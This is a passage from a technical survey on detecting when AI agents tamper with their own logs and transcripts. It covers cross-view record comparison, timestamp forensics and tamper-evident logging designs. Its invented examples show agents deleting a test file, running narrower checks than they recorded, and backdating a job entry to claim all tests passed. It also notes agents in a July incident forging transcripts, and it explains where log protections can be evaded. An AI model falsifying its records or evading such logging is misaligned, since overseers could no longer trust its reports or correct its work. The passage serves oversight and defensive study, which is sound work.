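When an event appears in both lists but with different content, somebody may have altered the entry in I. The first step may also have failed, for instance because the investigator did not expand a variable or an alias, or because a log cuts off long arguments. Some agents in the July incident could forge the command in a transcript. This comparison should reveal such a forgery, because a process record made on the host would contain the command that ran.

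Much of the work is in the third step. If just 1% of the 460 or so tool executions in a typical coding session failed to match for innocent reasons, an investigator would have four or five false leads per session, before counting the further programs that each command started. A rule broad enough to remove them all, such as ignoring every program that Python starts, would also discard the traces of anything the agent did through Python.

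### A worked example

In this invented case, an agent had to repair a program that handles dates, and then reported that all the tests passed. It worked in one interactive shell with timestamps turned on, while the host recorded every program that started in its container. The times in the two records already agree, and the host's audit system reported no lost entries.

| | Time | Shell history (I) | Process record (O) | Result |
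|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | `cd /work/app` | – | Explained: built-in command |
| 2 | 14:03:02 | `python -m pytest` | `python -m pytest` | Match |
| 3 | 14:05:40 | `cat $LOG` | `cat /work/app/test.log` | Match once the variable has its value |
| 4 | 14:06:30 | `make` | `make` | Match |
| 5 | 14:06:31 | – | `gcc`, started by `make` | Explained: nobody typed it |
| 6 | 14:08:00 | – | Health check, started by the container service | Explained: not the agent's |
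| 7 | 14:09:30 | – | `rm tests/test_leap.py`, started by the agent's shell | Only in O |
| 8 | 14:10:05 | `python -m pytest` | `python -m pytest` | Match |
| 9 | 14:12:20 | `python check_dates.py --all` | `python check_dates.py --sample 5` | Different content |
| 10 | 14:15:00 | `python -m pytest --slow` | – | Only in I |

Four events match and three have innocent explanations, which leaves rows 7, 9 and 10 unexplained. In row 7, the agent's shell deleted a test file, but the shell history doesn't include the command. A crash is unlikely to have caused the gap, because the commands before and after it are all present. A history filter could have excluded the command, so the shell's settings are the first thing to check. The agent may also have had a good reason to delete the file, but comparing commands cannot establish that.

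Row 8 shows why matching entries still need some attention. The tests ran at the time recorded in the shell history, and they may well have passed, but one test file had already been deleted. An investigator who looked only at mismatches would see the deletion but might not connect it with the report that every test passed.

In row 9, the shell history shows a command to check all the dates, but the process record shows a command to check a sample of five. Neither line contains a variable that could explain the difference. Bash sometimes keeps lines that a user edited but did not run, which could in principle cause this mismatch. That is unlikely with an agent, which normally sends whole commands through the harness and has little need to recall and edit earlier ones with the arrow keys.

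The slow tests in row 10 probably never ran. A mistyped command would also leave a history line with no matching process record, but row 2 shows that Python was installed and that the same test command had worked earlier. The next step is to check the transcript for results from the slow tests, which would also be false.

### Origins in rootkit detection

Security researchers developed this method to find rootkits, which hide an intruder's files and programs by making the operating system return incomplete results. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a Microsoft tool that gets a list of files from Windows in the ordinary way, then reads the file table on the disk directly. Any file that appears only in the second list has been hidden. The paper cites an earlier, smaller-scale use of the idea, a 1999 article on exposing a doctored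 file-listing command by comparing its output with that of another command.

GhostBuster compares two views of a machine at the same moment, while the older tool Tripwire compared a machine with an earlier snapshot of itself. Tripwire's method can reveal malware that makes no attempt to hide, but it also flags every legitimate change. GhostBuster produces few false alarms because legitimate programs rarely hide files.

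The main test used ten programs that hide files by six techniques. Some were rootkits or Trojans, one was a commercial keystroke logger, and four were commercial products for hiding folders. GhostBuster detected the files hidden by each of the ten. It also found the entries that six programs had hidden in the Windows configuration database and the processes that four had hidden. Scans for hidden files took between 30 seconds and 7 minutes on seven machines, and 38 minutes on an eighth with a much fuller disk.

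The researchers then repeated the second scan after starting the computer from a clean CD, so that no rootkit could interfere with it. This was safer but produced false alarms, because ordinary software had created log files and temporary files between the two scans. Most machines had two or fewer false alarms. One had seven, which fell to two when the researchers switched off a management service and scanned again.

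One of their smaller experiments resembles the situation of an agent in a virtual machine. They infected a virtual machine with a rootkit called Hacker Defender, listed its files from inside, shut it down, and examined its virtual disk from the host. Comparing the two scans revealed every hidden file, with no false alarms because nothing on the disk could change between them. On Linux and FreeBSD, tests with several rootkits gave at most four false alarms each.

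These low rates probably do not apply to shell histories. GhostBuster compared two lists that should be identical, but a complete shell history and a complete process record differ in many places even when nobody has altered either. The rates are more relevant to comparing a transcript with the arguments of the shells that a harness started, which also normally match closely.

A virtual machine's hypervisor, the software that runs it from the host, offers another outside view. Jiang, Wang and Xu, in *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction*, argue for using it because malware can attack a security tool that runs inside the same machine. Jones, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2008), in *VMM-based Hidden Process Detection and Identification using Lycosid*, describe a system that uses a hypervisor to look for hidden processes. Lycosid infers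 when processes start and end from how the guest machine manages memory, without reading the guest's own process list. It then compares the resulting count with the number that an ordinary program inside the guest reports.

The two counts are never taken at the same instant, so on a busy machine they often disagree by chance. Lycosid therefore collects about one pair per second and tests the differences statistically. The null hypothesis is that the hypervisor's count is no higher than the guest's, meaning that nothing is hidden. About once a minute, Lycosid applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to up to 600 recent pairs. This test does not require the differences to follow a normal distribution. Lycosid raises an alarm if the probability of a result at least this extreme, with nothing hidden, is below 2 × 10⁻⁶. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so this threshold should give about one false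 alarm per year.

Jones and colleagues tested Lycosid on Windows and Linux with a single hidden process, which is the hardest case to detect, while other processes started at up to 100 per second. Lycosid detected the hidden process in every trial, although it needed several minutes under the heaviest load. It slowed the guest by 0.7% when building software and by 5.3% in the worst benchmark. In 11 hours with nothing hidden, it raised no false alarms. The researchers say this supports their predicted false-alarm rate but doesn't prove it. The support is modest because 11 hours allow only about 660 tests, so even a rate several hundred times higher could easily have produced no false alarms.

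After detecting a hidden process, Lycosid still has to identify it, because the hypervisor and the guest number their processes differently. It calculates how much processor time is missing from the guest's figures and uses regression to find the processes whose activity best accounts for it. This picked out the right process among as many as 50, and also worked when five were hidden. It failed on processes that were nearly always idle. When one ran for only 2.5 milliseconds between pauses of half a second, Lycosid could not identify it in any trial, though it never picked the wrong one. Making every process use more processor time than normal often let Lycosid identify the hidden one.

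An agent's commands pose the opposite problem, because many finish within a second. GhostBuster's process scan took up to five seconds, and Lycosid was designed for hidden programs that run for hours or days, so either could miss a short command. The comparison in the worked example therefore uses a log of every program start rather than occasional lists of running programs.

### Two records with the same source

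GhostBuster's tests also exposed the method's main weakness. The FU rootkit removed its process from the Windows kernel list that GhostBuster's standard low-level scan read. Both scans drew on this list, so both omitted the process and the comparison found no difference. Wang and colleagues detected the process by reading a different kernel structure, which Windows needed for other purposes and FU had not altered.

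Monitoring from outside the machine is not enough to prevent this. As Jones and colleagues point out, a hypervisor that reads the guest's own process list has no advantage over a tool inside the guest, because both get their information from the guest. A record's independence depends on where the event was first observed. If a program in the sandbox prints false output, that output reaches the transcript, and the agent's progress notes, its final report and a monitor's summary may all repeat it. An investigator might count four records in agreement, but all of them depend on the same text from the sandbox. A process record from the host would be a second source for whether the command ran, though not for what it printed.

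The shell history and the audit log are normally separate records, but an agent that gains administrator rights in a virtual machine may be able to change both. A match between them is then much weaker evidence than it looks, and the process record has to come from the host or from copies sent off the machine before the agent gained those rights.

The comparison must also use the same copy of the editable record that people rely on. Jones and colleagues considered a rootkit that hides a process from the administrator's tools but shows it to Lycosid, so Lycosid's two counts would agree. They propose giving the administrator's monitor and Lycosid the same list. Similarly, an agent's process record should be compared with the exact transcript file that the grader or reviewer reads, since another copy may be accurate when the file they read is not.

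## Timestamps and the order of events

Cross-view comparison needs a second, independent record, which an investigator does not always have. The times and positions of entries in a single record can still expose a false entry, because whoever inserts or alters it has to make it fit the entries around it.

A timestamp is a copy of a clock's reading. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) point out in *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* that the reading alone does not show whether it marks when an event happened or when a program noticed it, or how far the clock was from the correct time. They checked 38 papers on intrusion detectors that use process records. In 28 of them, the researchers trust the records or treat manipulation as out of scope, and none of the 38 specifies which conclusions would still hold if entries were deleted, delayed or forged.

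### Conflicts between a false entry and its surroundings

The most basic check is that effects do not come before their causes. Willassen (2008), in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, turned this into a formal rule. If event *b* depends on the effects of event *a*, then *a* happened first. On a clock that never moves backward, the timestamp τ of *a* therefore cannot be later than that of *b*:

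*a* → *b* implies τ(*a*) ≤ τ(*b*)

If one event must happen before another, its timestamp should not be later than the other's. The two timestamps can be equal because a clock may not distinguish events that are very close together. For example, a program cannot read a file before something has created it, so a log that shows the read before the creation contains a mistake somewhere.

The clock may be wrong, since clocks sometimes jump backward. Willassen hypothesizes the clock's error at each moment, subtracts it from the timestamps, and checks again whether causes precede their effects. In one example, an event dated February 9, 2003 is a necessary cause of an event dated December 12, 2002, which refutes the hypothesis that the clock was always right. Another test is to look for timestamps that the clock could never have shown. If somebody moved a clock straight from 14:00 to 15:00, it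 never read 14:30, so a timestamp of 14:30 contradicts that account. Passing these tests does not prove a hypothesis about the clock.

Sequence numbers give a similar check that does not depend on the clock. A missing number may mean somebody deleted an entry, and a number out of order with the timestamps may mean somebody changed a timestamp or added an entry later. But some databases skip numbers in normal use, for instance after a failed write, so an examiner has to know how the program assigns them.

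Durations can be implausible too. If a transcript shows a large program compiling from scratch in two seconds, the output is probably not from that command. However, build tools reuse earlier work, so a repeated build can finish that quickly. The best check is to compare the duration with other runs of the same command on the same machine.

Linux stores several times for each file, including when its content was last modified and when its metadata (such as its name or permissions) last changed. Programs can set the modification time, but the kernel normally sets the change time itself. A file with a modification time in March and a change time this afternoon may therefore have a false date, or it may have come out of an archive this afternoon, because unpacking usually restores the original modification time. Process records can reveal a conflict, for example if the kernel recorded the last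 write to a file at 15:10 but the file's modification time is 11:00. Heinzl and Nissl advise ruling out clock errors, mistaken identity and operations that preserve timestamps before treating such a conflict as evidence of manipulation.

In the case between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, examiners compared times inside databases with times in the file system to detect backdating, according to *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024). The examiners also recovered older copies of the databases to find altered or deleted rows.

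Timestamps from different machines need a margin for error. If one clock may be wrong by up to one second and another by up to three, investigators can tell which event came first only when the timestamps differ by more than four seconds. The margin can be large. A 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, cited by Heinzl and Nissl, found that only about 74% had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock. A container normally avoids this problem because it uses its host's clock, but a virtual machine keeps its own. The margin is also wider when investigators have to reconstruct the times, as METR did for the July transcripts.

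### Building a timeline

Examiners usually start with explicit timestamps. Tools such as the open-source program Plaso extract them from the file system, databases and logs, convert them to one format and sort them into a single list. The order is correct only if the time zones are right, and it cannot be more precise than the timestamps. The FAT file system, for example, stores a file's creation time to within 10 milliseconds, its last write to within two seconds, and its last access only to the day. If a program opened two files on the same day, an examiner cannot tell from the last access dates which it opened first.

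Implicit order can fill some of these gaps. Lines in a log normally appear in the order in which a program wrote them, and many databases give each new row a higher number than the last. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini et al., 2024) presents a way to combine such information with ordinary timestamps. The method puts each type of information in its own "time domain", where values can be compared, and links the domains in two ways. Coincidence means two values refer to the same moment, such as the row number and the timestamp of one database entry. Precedence means one value must have existed before the other. The paper calls the combined order a hyper timeline.

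The main example comes from a teaching case. A woman suspected of attempted homicide on the evening of May 26, 2016 claims she was watching YouTube videos at the time, and her browser history seems to confirm it. But row 338 of the history has the time 19:49:05, while rows 373 and 378 have the earlier times 19:47:26 and 19:47:39. The row order and the time order contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. The suspect had changed the computer's clock to create an alibi. The prototype software found the contradiction automatically, taking up to two minutes for about 800 values.

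Row numbers and file positions were not designed to measure time. Counters can return to zero, and programs may reuse the space of deleted entries, so an examiner has to study the software that produced the numbers and positions. Dreier and colleagues add that dividing the evidence into too many domains leaves fragments with no links between them, while using too few can hide a contradiction.

Neither kind of information shows what the correct time was. To establish that, examiners look for a time anchor. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an artifact with both a timestamp from the machine's clock and a matching one from a reliable outside source. The difference between the two timestamps is the clock's error, or skew. A web page saved by a browser can be an anchor, because the browser records the local time and the server's reply includes the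 server's time. In a sandbox, a download from a package server or a provider's log of the requests that a harness sent to the model may also serve as an anchor.

The researchers tested anchors on two identical Windows virtual machines, leaving one clock alone and setting the other back by 2 hours and 55 minutes. Saved pages and times embedded in web addresses revealed the skew to within about a minute. But they also gave false alarms on the machine with the correct clock, where many saved pages differed from the server's time by hours or even days, perhaps because some servers report when somebody uploaded a page or have inaccurate clocks themselves. The same skew across several unrelated servers is therefore much stronger evidence of a wrong clock than one mismatch, which is weak evidence.

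Even good anchors may not show when an event between them happened. Suppose an anchor shows that a clock was right at 10:00, and a file has an access time of 10:02. The access could have happened at 15:02 if somebody had set the clock back five hours in the meantime. Vanini and colleagues therefore look for signs that the clock changed. In a second test, they set a clock back almost four hours and later let Windows correct it. Windows logged the old and new times for both changes. The method covers only wrong clocks, because they assumed nobody had edited the timestamps afterward.

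### One inserted entry

In this invented case, an agent had to pass all of a program's tests before submitting a change for review. The sandbox has a job log, which the agent could edit, that numbers jobs consecutively as they start. The table lists the jobs in order of their recorded times.

| Job | Recorded time | Entry | Outside time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 10:02:10 | Full tests with library 2.0: 3 of 240 failed | – |
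| 62 | 10:09:40 | Program rebuilt after an edit | – |
| 65 | 10:12:00 | Full tests with library 2.1: all 240 passed | – |
| 63 | 10:15:20 | Change submitted for review | 10:15:20, review server |
| 64 | 10:21:05 | Library 2.1 downloaded | 10:21:04, package server |
| 66 | 10:31:10 | Documentation downloaded | 10:31:10, web server |

The recorded time of job 65 breaks two constraints. Job 65 has a higher number than job 64, so it should have started after 10:21:05. Its tests also used version 2.1 of the library, which the agent downloaded in job 64. Both constraints put job 65 at least nine minutes after its recorded time and nearly six minutes after the agent submitted its change. The outside times for jobs 63 and 64 show that the clock was right to within a second shortly before job 65.

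The most obvious explanation is that the agent added the entry later and gave it a time before the submission, but at least part of this pattern could have an innocent cause. The agent may have installed version 2.1 by hand, without a job entry, and really run the tests at 10:12. If a container reset then removed the library but not the job log, the agent would have had to download the library again at 10:21, and a network log would show both downloads. This sequence would explain the conflict over the library, but not why a job that started at 10:12 has the number 65.

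A clock fault could explain both conflicts. If the sandbox was a virtual machine, it may have restarted after the download with its clock 12 minutes slow. Tests that started at 10:24:00 would then have been logged at 10:12:00, and automatic synchronization could have corrected the clock before job 66. In that case the agent did submit its change too early, but nobody falsified the log.

Willassen's test refutes the hypothesis that the clock was always right, but not the hypothesis that it was slow when job 65 was recorded. Correcting job 65 by 12 minutes satisfies both constraints, and so would any correction between 9 minutes 5 seconds and 19 minutes 10 seconds. The investigator needs other evidence, such as a system log that mentions a restart or a clock change. A slow clock would also have affected every other program that wrote timestamps during those minutes. If their entries have normal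 times, the clock was not slow and somebody probably inserted or altered job 65. A process record from the host could then help show whether the tests ran at all.

### How often analysts recognize forgeries

The forger in that example was careless about the job number and the library. Heinzl and Nissl warn that forged timestamps can also be consistent with one another, in which case comparing them will not reveal the forgery. Felix Freiling and colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg have run several experiments on how often forgers convince an analyst.

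In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018), students received a copy of a Linux disk and had to make it look as though somebody had visited a website and downloaded pictures from it. Each student then examined one disk, chosen at random from the forgeries and from originals on which the visit had really taken place. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) repeated the exercise in *Tampering with digital evidence is hard* with copies of a laptop's memory, in which forgers had to plant traces of a connection to a server. They also gave the memory copies to professionals in a contest at a forensics conference. In *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022) reviewed the earlier results and ran an experiment in which forgers had to remove the traces of a website visit instead of adding them.

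| Forger's task | Analysts | Forgeries recognized | Originals recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add website visit to disk | 11 students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Add connection to memory | 22 students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Add connection to memory | 5 professional teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Remove website visit from disk | 22 students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Remove website visit from disk, revised instructions | 21 students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
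| Remove website visit from disk | 14 professional teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

In another round of the 2018 experiment, forgers could change the disk only through a script they wrote, and six students classified all six disks correctly.

Across the table, analysts recognized 83% of the forgeries that added evidence and 69% of those that removed it. This fits the idea that a false entry has to agree with its surroundings, whereas a removed one may leave little to check. But the groups and tasks also differed, and the second group of students did well at detecting removal. The most worrying result is in the last row, where the professionals missed 20 of 54 forgeries and mistook 17 of 47 originals for forgeries, which is not much better than guessing.

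Convincing forgeries took hours to make. The students spent an average of 532 minutes on a forged disk and 927 minutes on a forged memory image. Students who correctly recognized a forged memory image needed 375 minutes on average, while the two who were fooled had spent 60 and 240 minutes. Professionals in the memory contest took about three minutes per image, but that figure is unreliable because teams could work on several images at once and the software did not record when they first opened each one.

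Conflicting times exposed some of the memory forgeries. In one, the forger had changed the times in the shell history but not the start time of the matching process. Analysts also found commands listed twice and incomplete entries, and noticed that traces a real connection would have left were missing.

The samples are small, and Schneider, Wolf and Freiling say that their results are not statistically significant. The contest figures for memory images come from 5 of the 15 teams. The researchers chose these five partly because the teams mostly seemed not to be guessing, although one seemed to guess toward the end. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues repeated their student experiment because of problems with the first attempt, and they conclude that the wording of the task is particularly hard to get right.

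The analysts also knew which event was in question, and about half of the images were forged. Forgeries are presumably much rarer in ordinary logs. If 1 log in 100 were forged and analysts performed as well as the professionals in the memory contest, only about 9% of the logs they flagged would be forgeries.

### Tampering on a running system

All these forgers worked on a copy of a disk or memory, so their own activity left no traces in it. An agent that edits files in its sandbox is changing the system that records its actions. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) examines this situation, which it calls live tampering. Ten students had two weeks to make two past events on a running Windows machine appear in the opposite order. They had administrator rights but were not allowed to edit the disk from outside.

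The study calls contradictions in the altered evidence first-order traces. Second-order traces come from the act of tampering, such as evidence that somebody ran an editing tool. Removing second-order traces created more of them, which one student described as a "chain of issues". Another did not try to remove them because it seemed practically impossible and likely to "continue indefinitely". Most students concentrated on the records of the applications involved, and few altered lower-level file system records. The researchers conclude that perfect forgeries may be nearly impossible on a running system.

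That conclusion rests on ten students with similar training and one scenario, and the study was designed to explain why tampering is difficult, not to measure how often analysts detect it. Several students left records alone because they did not know how to change them or had limited time, whereas a capable agent may know more and work faster. But an agent must still act on the system to change records, and those actions can be visible, as the July agents' preparations for spoofing were.

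### Rating records by their resistance to tampering

When two timestamps conflict, an examiner has to decide which to trust. Eoghan Casey's Strength of Evidence scale, or C-Scale, gives more weight to a conclusion when several independent sources support it and when those sources are hard to tamper with. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger propose a way to judge the latter. They rate each source from 1 (low concern about tampering) to 3 (high concern) on seven factors:

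- whether the user can see it
- whether the user has permission to change it
- whether the machine has software that can edit it
- whether there are signs that somebody opened it with such software
- whether it is encrypted
- how difficult its file format is to edit
- how easily somebody could automate changes to it

Connecting a USB device to a Windows computer, for example, leaves traces in several places. A plain-text installation log scores 3 on five of the seven factors. The Windows event logs are also visible and unencrypted, but they score 1 for software because Windows has no built-in tool for editing individual entries. If the two give different connection times and there is no other evidence, the event logs are more reliable. Both sources are harder to change on a company computer where the user is not an administrator.

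The scores should not be added up, because a 3 for visibility does not mean the same as a 3 for permissions. They are also the researchers' own judgments. Vanini and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on how much each factor matters, and that a more detailed scale would be needed for serious attackers.

For an agent, a shell history in its own account would score 3 for permissions, software, encryption and format. A process record on the host would score 1 for permissions if the agent has no access to the host. Visibility probably matters less for agents than for people, since an agent in a command shell can list hidden files as easily as ordinary ones.

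The study of live tampering adds factors that the seven leave out. One is whether a record has a built-in integrity check, such as a signature that becomes invalid if the text changes. Another is whether part of the evidence is out of the tamperer's reach. Several of the students were reluctant to alter an email's time because the mail server might still have the original.

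## Logs that reveal later changes

Most of the forgeries described so far were found because they conflicted with other evidence, such as a process record, a job number or a file's change time. A tamper-evident log has such a check built in. The program that writes the log, called the logger, seals each entry by adding a value that depends on the content of the log so far. If somebody later changes a sealed entry, the values no longer match the log, and a verifier can detect this without a copy of the original.

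### From a hash chain to a changing key

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice any change to an entry changes its hash.

A hash chain links the entries together. Let *m*(*i*) be entry number *i* and H the hash function. The logger starts from a fixed value *h*(0) and computes

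*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i*−1), *m*(*i*))

Each hash depends on the new entry and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log. If somebody changes entry 300 of 1,000 and nothing else, the stored *h*(300) no longer matches the hash that the verifier recomputes, so the verifier can tell that the log was altered at that entry.

A chain alone gives little protection against anyone who controls the whole file, because calculating the hashes requires no secret. Whoever changed entry 300 can also recalculate the 701 hashes from *h*(300) to *h*(1,000), which takes a computer well under a second. The chain is then consistent again, and a verifier can detect the change only if they kept one of the old hashes somewhere else.

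One remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key. But the key has to be on the machine so that the logger can tag new entries, and an intruder with administrator rights can find it and tag a rewritten log.

The solution is to change the key after every entry:

*k*(*i*+1) = H(*k*(*i*))

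The logger tags entry *i* using *k*(*i*), hashes *k*(*i*) to get the next key, and erases the old one. Hashes are practically impossible to reverse, so an intruder who finds *k*(701) can compute *k*(702) and every later key, but not *k*(700). The verifier keeps the first key on another machine and derives the rest from it, so it can detect changes to entries tagged before the break-in. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property in 1997 and called it forward integrity.

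A year later, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* combined the changing key with a hash chain in a full protocol. The logger tags the chain's latest hash, so one valid tag authenticates all the entries before it. The logger also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's authentication key. This prevents an intruder from reading old entries and lets the trusted machine give a reviewer read-only access to selected ones. This could be useful for agent transcripts, which may contain passwords or private data.

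### A break-in at entry 700

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and an intruder takes over the machine just after the logger has sealed entry 700 and replaced the key. The intruder finds *k*(701). Nobody can change entries 1 to 700 without detection. Entries 701 to 1,000 may be accurate, but their tags are no evidence of that, because the intruder has the keys to produce valid tags for any content. If the intruder arrives after the logger has sealed entry 700 but before it has replaced the key, *k*(700) is exposed too, and only entries 1 to 699 are safe, as Schneier and Kelsey point out in a footnote.

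An investigator cannot tell from the tags that the break-in happened at entry 700, since all 1,000 can be valid. The investigator has to date it from other evidence, such as a process record of a program that unexpectedly gained administrator rights. Choosing the earliest plausible time is safer, because a date that is too late would mean trusting entries the intruder may have written. The intruder can also delete the first 700 entries. The verifier will detect the deletion but cannot recover the entries.

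Forward integrity assumes that the machine is trustworthy until somebody takes it over. For an agent, the equivalent of a takeover is the moment its commands can first read the logger's key. If the logger runs inside the sandbox and the agent has administrator rights there from the start, its commands can read the key before the first entry is written, so the changing key protects nothing. The same is true if the harness keeps the key in a file that the agent's account can read.

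### Merkle trees and short proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a different design, in which the logger is never trusted, even at the start. Auditors on other machines regularly ask the logger for proof that it has not changed the log. The proofs come from a Merkle tree. The logger hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root, so an auditor who holds the 32-byte root can check the whole log against it.

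Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries takes 20 rounds to reach the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the logger supplies the other hash in the pair at each of the 20 levels. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the first supplied hash, hashes again, and continues upward. If the final result equals the root, the entry is in the log and unchanged. This inclusion proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

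With a hash chain, the auditor would need a hash for every entry after the chosen one. For an entry picked at random, that averages about 524,000 hashes, or nearly 17 MB. For 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype's proof took 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. Agent sessions are usually much smaller. Khan and K S counted an average of 2,270 raw records, and a log of that size would need only 12 hashes per proof.

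An inclusion proof does not stop a dishonest logger from building a new tree that omits an entry and publishing its root. Crosby and Wallach therefore add an incremental proof, which shows that a newer root covers the same early entries as an older one. Suppose an auditor has the root for the first 700 entries and later receives the root for all 1,000. The logger must supply hashes from which the auditor can compute both roots. If the logger altered entry 300 after issuing the first root, it cannot supply such hashes, even if an intruder has controlled the logger since the first entry.

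These logs reveal later changes only if auditors keep old roots and demand proofs. Crosby and Wallach warn that whoever controls the logger can tamper undetected with any event they know nobody will audit. Auditors also have to compare their roots with one another, because whoever controls the logger could give each of them a different version of the log. Someone can still alter an entry undetected until a root that covers it leaves the machine, which may take up to an hour if the logger sends out roots hourly.

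The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine computed the digital signatures. Even at the slower rate, it could process an average agent session's records in less than two seconds, so processing time is not a good reason to leave transcripts unsealed. Process records are harder to seal fast enough, because programs on a busy computer can make hundreds of thousands of system calls per second.

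### Entries missing from the end

Truncation, the removal of entries from the end of a log, is harder to detect than a change in the middle because the remaining entries are still consistent with one another. If somebody deletes everything after entry 650, the first 650 entries still form a valid chain with valid tags, and the deleted entries may be the ones that recorded the break-in.

Schneier and Kelsey's remedy is a closing record. When the logger finishes, it writes and seals a final entry, then erases its key. An intruder who arrives at entry 700 cannot end the log at entry 650 with a valid closing record, because the logger has already erased *k*(651). The logger also registers each log with the trusted machine at the start, so a whole log cannot disappear unnoticed.

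A missing closing record suggests tampering, but a crash can also cause it. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) criticizes tamper-evident systems for raising false alarms after harmless crashes, which can destroy entries or tags that were still in memory. Such false alarms could be common in agent sandboxes. In July 2026, container resets contributed to gaps in most of the transcripts that METR read, and a check for closing records might have flagged many sessions in which no agent had altered the log.

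Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) built CUSTOS, a logging system for Linux that handles shutdowns more carefully. Its signing key is in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read. When an auditor on another machine asks for the log, the enclave signs the latest entries and the response as a whole, so a shortened log fails the check. An intruder might instead kill the logger before it can sign. CUSTOS detects this with a hardware counter that goes up each time the logger starts. A normal shutdown saves a matching value to disk. After a forced stop, the saved value is out of date, so the logger reports an error when it restarts, and the next audit detects the error.

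Machines running CUSTOS can also audit one another at random and keep copies of one another's logs. A compromised machine might still escape detection if every machine that audits it is also compromised and cooperates. Paccagnella and colleagues calculate that, in a network of about 100 machines with half of them compromised, the chance of this is 5.9% if four machines must hold a copy of each block of entries and 0.06% if ten must.

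*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system whose logger keeps one running tag that covers all the entries so far. An older system, KennyLoggings, stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries. Zhao and colleagues prove that this leaves it open to truncation, because an old tag is still valid for the shorter log that existed when the system made it. Nitro addresses this weakness by encrypting the copies it stores.

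These stored copies also help an investigator after tampering. The verifier finds the last stored tag that still matches and keeps the entries up to that point, whereas a single tag for the whole log shows only that something is wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this on two simulated attacks, with 20 repetitions. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the intact entries. It stored a tag for every entry in these tests, but it normally stores them only occasionally, which would locate a change less exactly.

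### The delay before sealing

A seal cannot protect an entry that the logger has not yet sealed. On Linux, the kernel normally queues new entries in memory until a separate program collects them and writes them to disk. An intruder who gains administrator rights before then can alter or remove the entries that describe the break-in.

Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, measured how long log entries waited before reaching the disk. Under heavy load, the delay was between 1 and 10 seconds with auditd (the standard program for Linux Audit) and sysdig, another common tool. With eAudit, a newer logger, it was around 100 milliseconds. But eAudit's average delay rose to nearly 10 seconds when the computer had little to do, because each processor core held its own entries and could not pass them on while idle.

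For comparison, the three fastest of 15 publicly known exploits that give an ordinary user administrator rights took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logger. An intruder could therefore finish before any of the three logging tools had saved the evidence. eAudit's problem with idle computers is especially relevant to agents, because a sandbox may be almost idle while the model generates its next command.

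Some systems move log entries out of an attacker's reach sooner. Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog around a small external device that stores entries and does not let the monitored computer erase them. Sending every entry separately would be too slow. On the fastest connection they measured, 1 MB blocks had 78 times the throughput of single 512-byte messages. HardLog therefore delays program starts and permission changes until the device has every entry so far, because attackers usually need one of these events to take control. It sends all other entries within 15 milliseconds. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) describe OmniLog in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*. OmniLog also needs special hardware, and it removes the delay of up to 15 milliseconds.

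Mishra and Sekar's own system, WinSeal, needs only ordinary hardware and a reliable network connection. In their tests, it sent log entries to a remote server typically after 0.7 to 5 milliseconds and always within 10. At its slowest, WinSeal takes slightly longer than the fastest exploit.

The other approach is to leave entries on the machine but seal them immediately. KennyLoggings, Nitro and QuickLog2 (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022, *Faster Yet Safer*) compute the tag inside the kernel as soon as an event occurs and then replace the key. By the time an intruder has administrator rights, the keys that sealed the earlier entries no longer exist. Nitro can therefore leave entries in memory for about a second without anyone being able to alter them undetected.

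An intruder could erase the last few milliseconds of entries from HardLog undetected, but everything earlier is safe on the device. With Nitro, an intruder might destroy all the entries still on the machine, and the verifier would detect the loss but could not recover their contents. An investigator trying to find out what an agent did would usually be better off with HardLog. WinSeal can combine the two approaches by sealing entries in the kernel before sending them off the machine.

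### What the protection costs

| System | How it protects entries | Delay before protection | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTOS | An enclave hashes each entry and signs at audits | Until Linux Audit delivers the entry | 2–7%, on top of ordinary logging |
| HardLog | An external device stores entries | None for program starts and permission changes, otherwise up to 15 ms | 6.3% on average, compared with no logging |
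| QuickLog2 | The kernel seals each entry | Almost none | About 10% in its own tests, 16–895% in Nitro's |
| Nitro | The kernel seals entries separately on each processor core | Almost none | 2–10 times better than earlier systems in everyday programs, 10–25 times under heavy load |
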